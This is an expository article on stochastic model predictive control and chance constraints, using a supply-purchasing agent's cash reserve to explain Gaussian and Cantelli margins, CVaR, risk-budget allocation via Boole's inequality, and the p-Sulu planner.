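# Stochastic model predictive control and chance constraints for learned AI agents

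## Planning under uncertainty and the meaning of a chance constraint

Stochastic model predictive control is a method for controlling a system whose future is partly random. At each step, a computer plans a short way ahead. It looks for the plan that best meets its objective while keeping the probability of breaking a stated limit, such as a maximum temperature or a minimum distance from a wall, below a level the user has chosen. Engineers call this requirement on the probability a *chance constraint*. The computer carries out the first action of the plan, observes the result and plans again. Chance constraints come from the operations research of the 1950s, and the planning loop comes from oil refineries and chemical plants, which have used it since the 1980s. Control engineers now combine the two on robots and vehicles whose behaviour comes partly from machine learning.

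When an agent acts over many steps in a world it predicts imperfectly, a designer can use a chance constraint to promise that a particular harmful event will happen with at most a stated probability over a stated period, given assumptions that other people can inspect. This is weaker than a promise that nothing will ever go wrong, which would usually be false, but stronger than a report that the tests went well, which is hardly a promise at all.

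### The parts of the problem and one planning cycle

Suppose a software agent buys supplies for a company. It starts with a balance of 100 and makes ten purchases of roughly equal planned size. Because it cannot predict prices exactly, each purchase adds an independent cost overrun with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a purchase planned at 9.5 may cost 8.9 or 10.7. The company accepts an occasional overdraft, but wants the balance to fall below zero at any step with probability at most 5%. The agent must decide how large a reserve to plan to leave unspent.

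*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on joining machine learning to control theory, sets out the standard vocabulary. The *state* x is the situation at a given step, here the balance. The *action* u is what the agent chooses, here the planned size of the next purchase. The *disturbance* w is what the agent can neither choose nor foresee, here the overrun. A *dynamics model* f gives the next state, x′ = f(x, u, w), which for the purchasing agent is x′ = x − u − w. A *constraint* is a condition on states and actions, usually in the form g(x, u) ≤ 0; the company's constraint is that the balance not be negative. The *policy* is the rule that maps the agent's observations to its next action, and the *horizon* is the number of steps the agent plans ahead.

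Model predictive control (MPC) makes a new plan before each action. The agent starts with a balance of 100. It uses the model to predict the balance after each of the ten purchases under different spending plans, and picks the best plan that respects the constraint. Suppose that plan holds back 5 and spends 9.5 on each purchase. The agent makes only the first purchase, which comes to 10.7 and leaves 89.3 instead of the planned 90.5. It then discards the rest of the plan and solves the problem again from 89.3, which gives nine purchases of about 9.37 each. In a factory that runs indefinitely, the planning horizon moves forward one step each time, which is why MPC is also called receding-horizon control. The purchasing agent stops after ten purchases, so its horizon gets shorter with each one.

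Replanning corrects for surprises after they happen. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, call this an implicit form of feedback and judge it inadequate, on its own, for dealing with uncertainty systematically. Suppose that the purchasing agent ignores overruns when it plans and that more spending is always better. Before the tenth purchase, it plans to spend everything it has left. Any positive overrun then puts the account below zero. If overruns are as often positive as negative, this happens half the time, however carefully the agent replanned earlier. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2013), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, observe more generally that an optimal plan typically reaches the limit of one or more constraints, which leaves no margin for error.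 For example, the shortest flight path around a storm runs along the storm's edge. A margin means a longer path or fewer supplies, so an optimising planner will include one only if the problem it solves requires it.

### Worst case or probability

*Robust* MPC provides a margin by planning for the worst case. It assumes that every disturbance lies in some bounded set and accepts only plans that respect the constraints for every disturbance in that set. If no overrun could exceed 3, the agent would hold back 30, enough for ten maximal overruns in a row. This doesn't require knowing how likely different overruns are, and if the bound is right, the balance never goes negative. But the agent gives up nearly a third of its budget to guard against a run of overruns that will practically never occur. Barbosa and Löfberg describe the early worst-case methods as overly conservative, to the point where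 the planning problem may have no solution. Later "tube" methods plan a nominal path, add feedback that pulls the system back towards it, and keep the whole region of possible deviations inside the constraints. These methods are less wasteful but still ignore how often each disturbance occurs.

Unbounded noise is a harder problem. Engineers often model noise as Gaussian, a bell curve whose tails never reach zero. Worst-case formulations cannot be applied to such noise, according to *A Stochastic Tube-Based MPC Framework with Hard Input Constraints* (2026). If overruns are Gaussian, a reserve of 30 fails with a probability of roughly 10⁻²¹. This is negligible but not zero, and no larger reserve makes it zero as long as the agent buys anything. Real prices presumably have a ceiling, but nobody knows where it is, and a worst-case plan based on a generous guess soon has the agent buying almost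 nothing. Ono and colleagues conclude that the users of such a system must accept some risk and should be able to specify how much.

Unbounded noise also limits what we can guarantee about the agent's actions. If the policy cuts each purchase by the full amount of the previous overrun, a large enough overrun would require a negative purchase. *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (2025) lists the inability to enforce hard limits on actions as a general limitation of constrained stochastic control under such noise. However, the limitation depends on how the policy uses feedback. Some designs cap the correction, which keeps the action within its range however large the noise is. Barbosa and Löfberg instead put a chance constraint on the actions too.

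In the 1950s, Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds were scheduling heating oil production for Standard Oil of New Jersey, where demand depended on the weather (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958, *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*). According to a later history by Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, they first planned for the worst case by modelling the situation as a game against nature, but found that the solution amounted to assuming "clairvoyant malevolence" in the weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some winters could produce more than it could meet, and it had fallen short on several past occasions. The planners needed a way to express a policy that holds almost always. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) gave the method its general form and its name.

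In their formulation, the planner chooses *decision rules*, which may depend on whatever the planner has observed by the time of the decision. For example, a rule for the third period can use the weather of the first two. A fixed schedule is a decision rule that ignores all observations. Decision rules of this kind are now called policies.

### Single and joint chance constraints

A chance constraint replaces "g(x, u) ≤ 0" with

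P( g(x, u) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε, the *violation level*, is the largest probability of failure that the user will permit. When this applies to one condition at one time it is a *single* (or individual) chance constraint. For the purchasing agent, "the balance after the tenth purchase is at least zero with probability 95%" is a single constraint with ε = 0.05.

The company asked for more than that. It wants at most a 5% chance of an overdraft at any step, which is a *joint* chance constraint:

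P( x_1 ≥ 0 and x_2 ≥ 0 and … and x_10 ≥ 0 ) ≥ 0.95,

where x_k is the balance after k purchases. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), an overview of the field, traces the joint form to a 1965 paper by Miller and Wagner. The two forms can lie far apart. Take a system that satisfies a single constraint at the 5% level at each of ten steps. If failures at different steps were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%. If they always struck together it would be 5%. A figure per step therefore settles little about a whole run, and still less about a system that runs indefinitely, a caution that also appears in the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026).

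People usually mean joint constraints, which are harder to compute with. Barbosa and Löfberg explain that evaluating one exactly requires integrating over all the uncertain quantities at once, which gets harder with each added dimension. The usual remedy is to divide ε among the separate conditions using Boole's inequality.

If the purchasing agent keeps a reserve r, each planned purchase is (100 − r)/10. After ten purchases the planned balance is r, and the actual balance is r minus the sum of ten overruns. Variances of independent quantities add, so the standard deviation of that sum is √10, about 3.2. After nine purchases the planned balance is still a little over 10, and the standard deviation is 3. With r = 0 and symmetric overruns, the final balance is as likely as not to be negative. With r = 30, the agent is far safer than it needs to be. The right reserve between these values depends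 on the shape of the overrun distribution, which a mean and a standard deviation do not determine.

Different harms can have different probability limits. Ono and colleagues imagine passengers in a small automated aircraft flying from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts, with a scenic detour. The passengers accept a 1% chance that the flight misses one of its goals, such as the detour or the arrival in Bedford, but only a 0.0001% chance that it enters a storm or a no-fly zone. Two chance constraints express these limits directly, whereas the older practice of adding a large penalty for failure to the cost function does not, because no particular penalty corresponds to a particular probability.

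Limits on *expected* cost, which are common in reinforcement learning (training a policy by trial and error against a reward), fall short in a similar way. An expected overdraft of 1 could mean an overdraft of 2 in half of all runs or an overdraft of 100 in one run out of a hundred. However, if the cost counts violations, an expected count of at most 0.05 does guarantee that the probability of any violation is at most 5%. Chance constraints ignore the size of a violation, so an overdraft of one cent counts the same as an overdraft of 50. A company that cares about the size of its overdrafts needs a further constraint on size.

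### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

So far we have assumed that the distribution of the overruns is known, which makes ε the only probability in the guarantee. In practice, the company has to learn about the overruns from data. Suppose it sets the reserve using 500 old bills. The result now depends on chance in two ways, through which bills happened to be in the file and which overruns will occur in the next run. The violation level ε covers only the overruns in the next run. A second number, β, called the *confidence failure*, is the probability that the bills in the file are so unrepresentative that the certificate based on them is false.

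*Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026), a software toolbox for designing decisions from samples, calls each sampled realisation of the uncertainty a *scenario*. It defines the risk of a decision as the probability that the decision violates the constraint set by a newly drawn scenario. The risk is at most a computed level ε with probability at least 1 − β over the random draw of the N scenarios used in the design, where β is typically 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. The scenarios must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution, but that distribution can have any form and need not be known.

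Suppose ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶, and a million companies each collect their own data and set their own reserve. On average, at most one of them gets a false certificate. Each of the others has an agent that overdraws its account in at most one run out of twenty. Someone who mistakes β for the accident rate would think such an agent fails only once in a million runs. The 5% limit also holds only if the certificate is correct, which is easy to miss when looking only at ε. A false certificate puts no upper limit on the true rate.

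The mistake is easier to make because symbols vary from paper to paper. Many authors write δ for the probability that the confidence statement fails, while *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025) uses β for the violation probability. It is safer to check whether each probability is taken over future runs or over the data already collected.

### From a fitted model to a learned agent

In *Chance Constrained Model Predictive Control* (1999), Schwarm and Nikolaou added chance constraints to MPC for a case where the main uncertainty was in the model. They tested the method on a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture into two streams. They fitted linear models to 200, 500 and 1,000 noisy measurements, treated the fitted coefficients as normally distributed, and allowed a 1% probability of crossing a lower bound on one of the outputs. The chance-constrained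 controller stayed within the bound, while ordinary MPC, which treated the fitted model as exact, crossed it often and by a wide margin.

They also tried simply tightening the bound by a fixed amount, but the output still crossed the original bound even when they moved the tightened one all the way to the target value. The margin in their method varies with the planned control moves, because bigger moves magnify errors in the coefficients. The evidence is modest, since a handful of simulated responses cannot verify a 1% rate. That rate also applied to each output at each predicted step separately, so it was not a joint guarantee.

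A learned agent differs from the purchasing example in three respects. The first, which the distillation column shared, is that its model comes from data. Schwarm and Nikolaou could use a covariance matrix to describe the error in a short list of linear coefficients. Schoellig and colleagues report that reliable error estimates for neural networks remain difficult to obtain, and that even simple statistical models become overconfident when their assumed form is wrong. The purchasing agent's reserve depends heavily on the assumption that overruns are independent. If one supplier's price rise hit all ten purchases equally, the standard deviation of the total would be 10 instead of 3.2, and a reserve chosen for the smaller figure would fall short far more than 5% of the time.

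The policy may also be a neural network. At every step, an MPC controller solves a problem that includes the constraint, whereas a trained network maps observations straight to actions. The constraint may have been used only in training, or not at all. Schoellig and colleagues, in their comparison of methods, list no intrinsic guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning. Any assurance about such a policy has to come from outside the network, for instance from test runs or from a *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action and replaces those that could compromise safety.

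Finally, *the constraint may be hard to write down*. "The balance is not negative" is easy to write as a formula that a computer can check without error, but there is no such formula for "the agent bought nothing the company would object to." Many of the important harms from agents built on language models are like the second example, so a person or another model has to judge whether a violation occurred. If that judge misses some violations, the actual rate may exceed 5% even when the judged rate stays below it.

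## Turning one chance constraint into a safety margin

The purchasing agent still needs to know how much money to keep in reserve. Suppose first that it has only one condition to meet, which is that the balance after the tenth purchase must be nonnegative with probability at least 1 − ε. Estimating this probability by simulation for every candidate plan would be very slow, so control engineers try to replace it with an ordinary inequality that keeps the predicted value some margin away from the limit. The margin depends on ε and on how much the designer is willing to assume about the noise.

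### The margin for Gaussian noise

Write the constraint as g ≤ 0, where g is a linear function of the state and the actions. For the agent, g is minus the final balance, or S − r, where r is the reserve and S is the sum of the ten overruns. If the overruns are independent and Gaussian, g is Gaussian too. Let μ be its mean, which is the value the model predicts, and σ its standard deviation. Then g = μ + σZ, where Z is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and g ≤ 0 exactly when Z ≤ −μ/σ. This happens with probability Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that Z is at most z. Requiring this probability to be at least 1 − ε, and applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to both sides, gives

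μ + Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) σ ≤ 0.

This is exact. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, because Z stays below 1.645 in 95% of cases. For the agent, μ is −r and σ is √10, so the reserve must be at least 1.645 × 3.16, or 5.2. If the company allowed an overdraft in only 0.1% of runs, the factor would be 3.09 and the minimum reserve would be 9.8.

The plan can change σ as well as μ. *On convex problems in chance-constrained stochastic model predictive control* (Cinquemani, Agarwal and colleagues, 2009) uses policies that add a correction for each past disturbance to a planned action. Suppose the agent cuts each purchase by a fraction θ of the previous overrun. No later purchase can correct the tenth overrun, so the variance of the total is 9(1 − θ)² + 1. With no correction this is 10, as before. Correcting half of each earlier overrun reduces the reserve to 3.0, and correcting all of it reduces the reserve to 1.6.

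Cinquemani and colleagues show that a planner can optimise over such corrections efficiently because the constraint is convex. Any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable, so a solver can improve a plan step by step without getting stuck. The mean μ is linear in the plan. The standard deviation σ is the length of a vector that is also linear in the plan, so a half-and-half blend of two plans has a σ no greater than the average of theirs. Multiplying σ by a positive factor preserves this property, and Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is positive when ε is below one half. For larger ε the factor is negative and the argument fails, but safety limits rarely need to permit failure more than half the time.

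Few other chance constraints are this easy to handle. In *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) point out that a planner needs both a convex constraint and a probability it can compute, and call this combination a "rare commodity". For example, if the coefficients of a linear constraint are uniformly distributed in a box, the constraint is convex for ε below one half. But unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the probability both accurately and quickly in high dimensions.

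### Knowing only the mean and variance

The overruns may not be Gaussian. For example, each purchase might have a 2.2% chance of costing 6.6 more than planned and otherwise cost 0.15 less. These overruns are still independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but one large overrun uses up a reserve of 5.2. At least one occurs in about 20% of runs, four times the permitted rate.

Cantelli's inequality gives a margin that needs only the mean and the variance. For any c ≥ 0, if S reaches r, then (S + c)² is at least (r + c)². The probability that S reaches r is therefore at most the mean of (S + c)² divided by (r + c)², which works out as (σ² + c²)/(r + c)². This is smallest when c = σ²/r, and then

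P(S ≥ r) ≤ σ² / (σ² + r²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for r gives r = σ√((1 − ε)/ε). The constraint has the same form as before, with a larger factor:

μ + √((1 − ε)/ε) σ ≤ 0.

At ε = 5%, the factor is 4.36 instead of 1.645, which raises the agent's reserve from 5.2 to 13.8. At ε = 0.1%, the factor is 31.6 instead of 3.09, which raises the reserve from 9.8 to 99.95 and leaves 0.05 to spend on ten purchases.

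| Assumption about the overruns | Reserve at ε = 5% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5.2 | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| Exponential, shifted to mean 0 | 5.7 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| Mean and variance only | 13.8 | 31.5 | 99.95 |

The middle row applies when the designer knows the distribution and knows it is not Gaussian. Here most purchases come in slightly under plan and a few cost much more. For such cases, Ying, Löfberg and Hansson (2026) compute the probability directly in *A characteristic function framework for chance constraint programming*. They describe each disturbance by its characteristic function, a transform of its distribution. The characteristic function of a sum of independent disturbances is the product of their individual characteristic functions, and a numerical integral turns that product back into a probability. Their test case is a chain of three lakes with exponentially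 distributed rainfall.

With these exponential overruns, the Gaussian reserves would fail 6.4% of the time at the 5% level, which is not far off. At the 0.1% level they would fail 0.57% of the time, nearly six times the limit. Reserves for small violation levels depend on the far tail of the distribution, where there are few data to check the assumed shape. Stanford's *Chance Constrained Optimization* lecture slides call a 99.9% level meaningless for anyone unsure about the tails.

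If the company knows only the mean and variance, it cannot safely hold back much less than Cantelli's margin. If price jumps were rarer and larger, with a 0.53% chance of costing 13.7 too much, even a reserve of 13 would fail in 5.2% of runs. Ying and colleagues call margins based on mean and variance highly conservative, and Barbosa and Löfberg object to using Cantelli's margin when the noise is Gaussian. In the Gaussian case, a reserve of 13.8 would fail only about once in 150,000 runs. To hold back less, the company needs more information. If it also knew that no overrun could exceed 3, the worst-case reserve of 30 would cover every ε, including 0.1%, where Cantelli's margin takes nearly the whole budget.

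### Constraints that hold for every distribution in a set

Cantelli's margin is the simplest example of a *distributionally robust* (or ambiguous) chance constraint, which requires P(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε for every distribution in a set the designer chooses. For Cantelli's margin, this is a *moment set*, which contains all distributions with a given mean and variance. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses a moment set in stochastic MPC for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit, such as room temperature. The usual method splits the two-sided constraint into two one-sided ones and allows each a violation probability of ε/2. If the predicted value is midway between the limits and ε is 5%, each limit must then be at least 6.2 standard deviations away. The paper treats both sides together, which reduces this distance to 4.5.

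A moment set treats the variance as known, but the company would have to estimate it from old bills. A *Wasserstein ball* starts instead from a reference distribution, often the data themselves. It contains every distribution reachable from the reference by moving probability an average distance of at most ρ. If the reference is the Gaussian total and ρ is 0.1, which is small next to a standard deviation of 3.2, the reserve at ε = 5% rises from 5.2 to about 8.4. At 0.1% it rises from 9.8 to about 111, more than the agent's whole budget, so no plan satisfies the constraint. The second increase is so large because moving one thousandth of the probability by a distance of 100 adds only 0.1 to the average distance.

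A larger set is more likely to contain the true distribution, and it never requires a smaller margin. If the designer sizes the set from data, it misses the true distribution with some probability β, which is separate from ε.

### How bad a violation is

Suppose two plans both end with money left over in 95% of runs. In the other 5%, plan A ends overdrawn by 5 and plan B by 50. Both satisfy the chance constraint at ε = 5%, although the expected overdraft is 0.25 under plan A and 2.5 under plan B. A planner whose only limit on risk is the chance constraint will choose plan B if it costs slightly less.

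*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance that now also appears in risk limits for language-model agents, tells the plans apart. Let Z be the loss, here the amount overdrawn, with a positive balance counting as a negative loss. The *value-at-risk* at level 1 − ε is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ε. The chance constraint says that this number is at most zero. CVaR is the mean loss in the worst fraction ε of runs, or in a form that also covers distributions with jumps,

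CVaR = the minimum over τ of τ + E[max(Z − τ, 0)] / ε.

The CVaR is 5 for plan A and 50 for plan B, so the company rules out plan B if it requires a CVaR of at most 10.

The mean of the worst 5% of losses cannot be lower than the mildest of them, so CVaR is never below the value-at-risk. Requiring CVaR ≤ 0 therefore guarantees the chance constraint. Nemirovski and Shapiro derive this from a family of bounds that replace the yes-or-no count of violations with the mean of a convex, increasing function of the loss. They show that CVaR gives the tightest bound in the family, and that the CVaR constraint is convex whenever g is convex in the decision, even if the original chance constraint is not. The CVaR constraint is stricter than the chance constraint. With Gaussian overruns, CVaR ≤ 0 at the 5% level requires a reserve of 6.5 instead of 5.2, and the agent then overdraws in only about 2% of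 runs. Yi (2026) criticizes the same excess caution in methods that learn policies under chance constraints, most of which use CVaR or a similar substitute.

*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, a review by Geng and Xie (2019), derives Cantelli's factor √((1 − ε)/ε) from an upper bound on CVaR. For every distribution with the stated mean and variance, a reserve of 13.8 therefore keeps the average balance in the worst 5% of runs at zero or above, in addition to keeping overdrafts to 5% of runs.

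CVaR can be difficult to compute, so designers often estimate it from samples. At ε = 5%, an estimate from 500 runs depends on the worst 25. Geng and Xie warn that the sampled version may not be safe, and that the number of samples needed to make it safe was unknown.

Another option is an integrated chance constraint, which is Cinquemani and colleagues' term for a limit on the expected size of the violation. It is also convex under mild conditions. Plan A would satisfy a cap of 0.5 on the expected overdraft, but plan B would not. A plan that overdraws by 0.5 in every run would also satisfy the cap, so it does not replace a limit on the probability.

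### Limits on expected cost

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, random transitions and a reward. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds limits on expected total costs. Ono and colleagues argued in 2013 that this framework "cannot guarantee strict upper bounds on the probability of constraint violation". They are right for costs in general, as the cap on the expected overdraft shows.

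The earlier claim is too strong as it stands. If the cost is the number of violations, C, a limit on its expected value also bounds the probability of any violation. C is at least 1 in every run with a violation and 0 in every other run, so P(C ≥ 1) ≤ E[C] by Markov's inequality. Ono, Pavone and colleagues proved this themselves a year later in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (2014), and noted that the resulting problem is a constrained Markov decision process.

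The bound is overly conservative when violations last several steps. If an overdrawn account typically stays overdrawn for four steps, limiting the expected count to 0.05 allows overdrafts in only 1.25% of runs. The designer can avoid this by adding a flag to the state that records whether a violation has already happened, and counting only the first violating step. The expected count then equals the probability of violation.

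The 2014 method also improves on the older practice of picking a large penalty by hand. It sets a penalty for each violation, finds the best policy under that penalty, computes the expected number of violations, and adjusts the penalty until that number meets the limit. This typically took 10 to 30 rounds, and the test problems included a simulated Mars landing with four million states at each time step.

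Many reinforcement learning algorithms discount later costs, which weakens the bound. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation at step 10 counts as 0.90, so a limit of 0.05 still keeps the probability of a violation within ten steps below 5.6%. A violation at step 1,000 counts as only 0.00004, so the limit barely constrains it. *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a discounted limit implies the joint chance constraint only when the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the horizon is short enough.

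Shen and colleagues also show that the best policy under a chance constraint may choose actions partly at random. Under mild continuity conditions, some optimal policy tosses a weighted coin in each state to choose between at most two actions. The purchasing agent could meet its 5% limit by tossing a fair coin to choose between a plan that overdraws in 10% of runs and one that almost never does. The limit holds on average over the tosses, but if the agent ends up with the riskier plan, the company faces a 10% chance of an overdraft.

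## Dividing a risk budget among steps and constraints

The reserves worked out so far protect only the balance after the tenth purchase. The company's 5% limit jointly covers all ten steps, and checking a plan against it directly means integrating over ten overruns at once. A grid with 20 values for each overrun has about ten trillion points, and the agent would have to go through them all for every plan it considered. *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (Li, Simpson-Porco and Smith, 2023) notes that such integrals generally have no formula. The set of acceptable plans is also usually nonconvex. For example, a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to the right may both be safe, while the path halfway between them hits it.

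Most designers therefore avoid computing the joint probability. They treat ε as a budget and give each constraint a share.

### Boole's inequality

Let A_k be the event that constraint k fails. By Markov's inequality, the probability of any failure is at most the expected number of failures. Constraint k adds 1 to that number with probability P(A_k), so the expected number is the sum of these probabilities:

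P(A_1 or A_2 or … or A_n) ≤ P(A_1) + P(A_2) + … + P(A_n).

This is Boole's inequality. If the designer ensures that each P(A_k) is at most ε_k, and the shares ε_k add up to at most ε, then the joint constraint holds. Each share defines a single chance constraint, which the designer can turn into a margin as before. The proof doesn't assume the events are independent, because expected values add up either way. The constraints can correspond to walls, storms or a software agent's tool calls, as well as to time steps.

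Boole's inequality becomes more conservative as the failures overlap more. Suppose a 5% risk budget is split evenly among ten constraints, so that each fails with probability 0.5%. If no two can fail in the same run, the chance of any failure is exactly 5%. If they fail independently, it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.89%. If they always fail together, it is 0.5%, and nine tenths of the budget goes unused.

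Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to be close to the first case, since hitting an obstacle at one time step doesn't usually imply hitting one at another. That is plausible for a vehicle that passes each obstacle quickly, but less so for a bank account, which tends to stay overdrawn, or for any system whose time steps are so short that its state hardly changes between them.

### Equal and unequal shares

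The simplest division gives each of the ten balances a 0.5% risk of overdraft. The Gaussian factor for 0.5% is 2.576, so the final balance needs a reserve of 2.576 × √10, or 8.15. The planned balance after nine purchases is then 17.3, nearly six standard deviations above zero, and the chance of an overdraft at that point is about four in a billion. Earlier overdrafts are even less likely. The agent's true chance of any overdraft is therefore about 0.5%, a tenth of what the company allows.

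If the agent instead allots a risk of one in a million to each of the first nine steps and the remaining 4.9991% to the last, the reserve falls to 5.2. To two figures, this is the same reserve as when only the final balance is constrained. The other nine constraints add almost nothing to the reserve because the agent never comes near violating them.

The division matters more if the company knows only the mean and variance of the overruns. With Cantelli's margin, equal shares require a reserve of 44.6. The best division lowers this to about 20.2 by giving 2.4% to the last step, 1.1% to the ninth and the rest to the first eight. That is still more than necessary. By Doob's inequality, which limits how high a running total is likely to climb, the 13.8 needed for the final balance alone would cover all ten steps.

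Ono and colleagues explain the idea with a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1%. Driving close to the wall shortens the path at a corner but gains nothing on a straight, so a good driver leaves a narrow margin at the corner and a wide one elsewhere.

### Iterative risk allocation

The agent knew in advance which step to favour. When a designer doesn't know, a computer can find out by repeatedly solving the planning problem, a procedure that Ono and Williams published in 2008 as *iterative risk allocation*:

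1. Divide the budget equally and find the best plan for those fixed shares.
2. Compute the probability with which each constraint would actually fail under that plan. Constraints that use their whole share are active, and the others have risk to spare.
3. Take some of the spare risk away and give it to the active constraints.
4. Solve again with the new shares, and repeat until the cost stops falling.

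For the purchasing agent, the first round gives a reserve of 8.15, with only the last step's constraint active. If each round moves half of the spare risk, the last step's share rises to 2.75%, then 3.9%, then 4.4%, and the reserve falls to 6.07, 5.58 and 5.38, approaching 5.2. The cost can't rise between rounds, because the previous plan still satisfies the new shares.

Moving all the spare risk at once would leave the ninth step with a limit of four in a billion, the risk it was already using. Any smaller reserve would raise the risk above that limit, so the agent would be stuck at 8.15.

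The procedure also stops too early when every constraint is active. Suppose the company has a second account whose final balance has a standard deviation of 1, and wants at most a 5% chance that either account ends overdrawn. Shares of 2.5% each require reserves totalling 8.16. Neither account has risk to spare, so the procedure leaves the shares unchanged. Yet giving 4% to the first account and 1% to the second would require only 7.86, because the same amount of extra risk reduces the required reserve more for the account with the larger uncertainty.

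A solver can avoid this by choosing the shares and the plan together. Ono and colleagues show that for linear systems with Gaussian noise and no obstacles, this combined problem is convex if the designer fixes the feedback in advance and ε is at most one half. The margin Φ⁻¹(1 − ε_k)σ_k is then a convex function of the share ε_k, and a standard solver finds the best division.

### The p-Sulu planner

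Ono and colleagues built p-Sulu (Probabilistic Sulu), a planner that optimises the shares of the risk budget. Its predecessor, Sulu, ignored uncertainty. The user lists the events of a mission, such as take-off and landing, and the regions the vehicle must stay in or avoid between them. The user also sets limits on the time between events and a probability limit for each group of conditions. The planner returns a schedule and a sequence of control actions.

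Obstacles need an extra step because a vehicle outside a rectangular obstacle must be beyond at least one of its four sides. For each time step, p-Sulu chooses one side and applies the safety margin to that side only. This is always sufficient, though slightly conservative. The planner searches through the possible sides and schedules by *branch and bound*. For each group of options, it solves an easier version of the problem and discards the group if even that solution is worse than the best plan found so far.

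The paper compares optimised with equal shares on 100 path-planning problems, each with a randomly placed obstacle and a 1% limit on the probability of failure. With equal shares, the average failure rate was 0.02%. With optimised shares it was 0.95%, or 0.96% when the plan included feedback, and the minimised objective was lower in all 100 problems, by about 8% on average. But the optimised plans took 25 to 55 seconds to compute, compared with 0.4 seconds for equal shares.

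Another planner applied the same penalty for failure in every case, and its failure probability ranged from 10% to 100% depending on where the obstacle was.

The larger simulations covered three flights by a small automated aircraft in Massachusetts and the approach of a Japanese cargo spacecraft to the International Space Station. Each range in the table covers the three flights.

| Condition | Permitted failure rate | Sulu | p-Sulu |
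|---|---|---|---|
| Flights: use the right runways | 10% | 99.6–99.9% | 9.1–9.2% |
| Flights: visit the scenic or whale-watching areas | 10% | 60–81% | 7.7–8.6% |
| Flights: avoid no-fly zones | 0.01% | 23–37% | 0.0026–0.0028% |
| Spacecraft: stay where laser navigation works | 0.5% | 92% | 0.24% |
| Spacecraft: reach every waypoint | 0.5% | about 100% | 0.29% |

For the flights, p-Sulu's plans had cost function values 11.5% to 13.6% higher than Sulu's in the results table (the paper's text gives slightly lower figures). These values are roughly proportional to fuel use. For the spacecraft, p-Sulu's total velocity change was only slightly higher, at 7.32 metres per second compared with 7.30 for Sulu.

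The spacecraft simulation also tested a more conventional approach that follows a predetermined path through the middle of the safe zone. It needed 8.73 metres per second of velocity change, which took about 12 kg more fuel, but its failure probabilities were below one in a million. The 0.5% limits were chosen for the study, not set by the space agency. An operator docking with a crewed station might well prefer to use the extra 12 kg of fuel for the lower risk.

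The simulated disturbances came from the same Gaussian model that the planner used, so these results show that the allocation works as intended when the model is right. The planner also checks the aircraft's constraints only once a minute, and the aircraft can fly up to 15 km between checks. In another of the paper's examples, the path appears to cut across an obstacle between two checks. Ono and colleagues attribute this to the time steps and say that tighter constraints can prevent it.

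A small change in the risk limit can produce a very different plan. In a simulated room, p-Sulu planned a path through a narrow passage, at a cost of 1.21, when the user allowed a 10% risk of collision. At 1%, it chose a longer route with a cost of 3.64. Lowering the limit to 0.1% increased the cost only to 3.84. It therefore helps to compare the plans for several values of ε before choosing one.

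### Choosing the feedback as well

p-Sulu's feedback is fixed before planning starts. But feedback changes how far the state is likely to stray from the plan, and so how much margin each share of risk buys. Ideally, the planner would choose both together. Barbosa and Löfberg, whose paper appeared in April 2026, explain why this is difficult. The margin is the product of σ_k, which depends on the feedback, and Φ⁻¹(1 − ε_k), which depends on the share. Each factor is convex over the relevant range, but their product is not. Earlier methods alternated, improving the shares with the feedback fixed and then the feedback with the shares fixed. According to Barbosa and Löfberg, this doesn't guarantee convergence even to a local optimum.

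Their solution is to prepare a menu of feedback laws in advance and let the planner pick one each time it plans. A yes-or-no variable stands for each law, and exactly one of them must be "yes". Since the computer can work out σ_k for every law beforehand, choosing a law amounts to choosing a known number. The product remains, but there are several ways to remove it. One is to take logarithms, which turns the constraint into

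log σ_k + log Φ⁻¹(1 − ε_k) ≤ log(−μ_k),

where μ_k is the predicted value of the constraint function and must be negative. The first term is now linear in the yes-or-no variables. The second is convex for shares up to about 16%, and the right-hand side is concave, so the constraint is convex apart from the yes-or-no choice. Two other versions use the reciprocal and the square root of Φ⁻¹ instead of its logarithm.

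None of these functions has a simple formula, so the method replaces each with a close, conservative approximation built from pieces that *conic* solvers, a fast class of convex optimisation software, can handle. The result is a mixed-integer conic problem, which commercial software solves by branch and bound.

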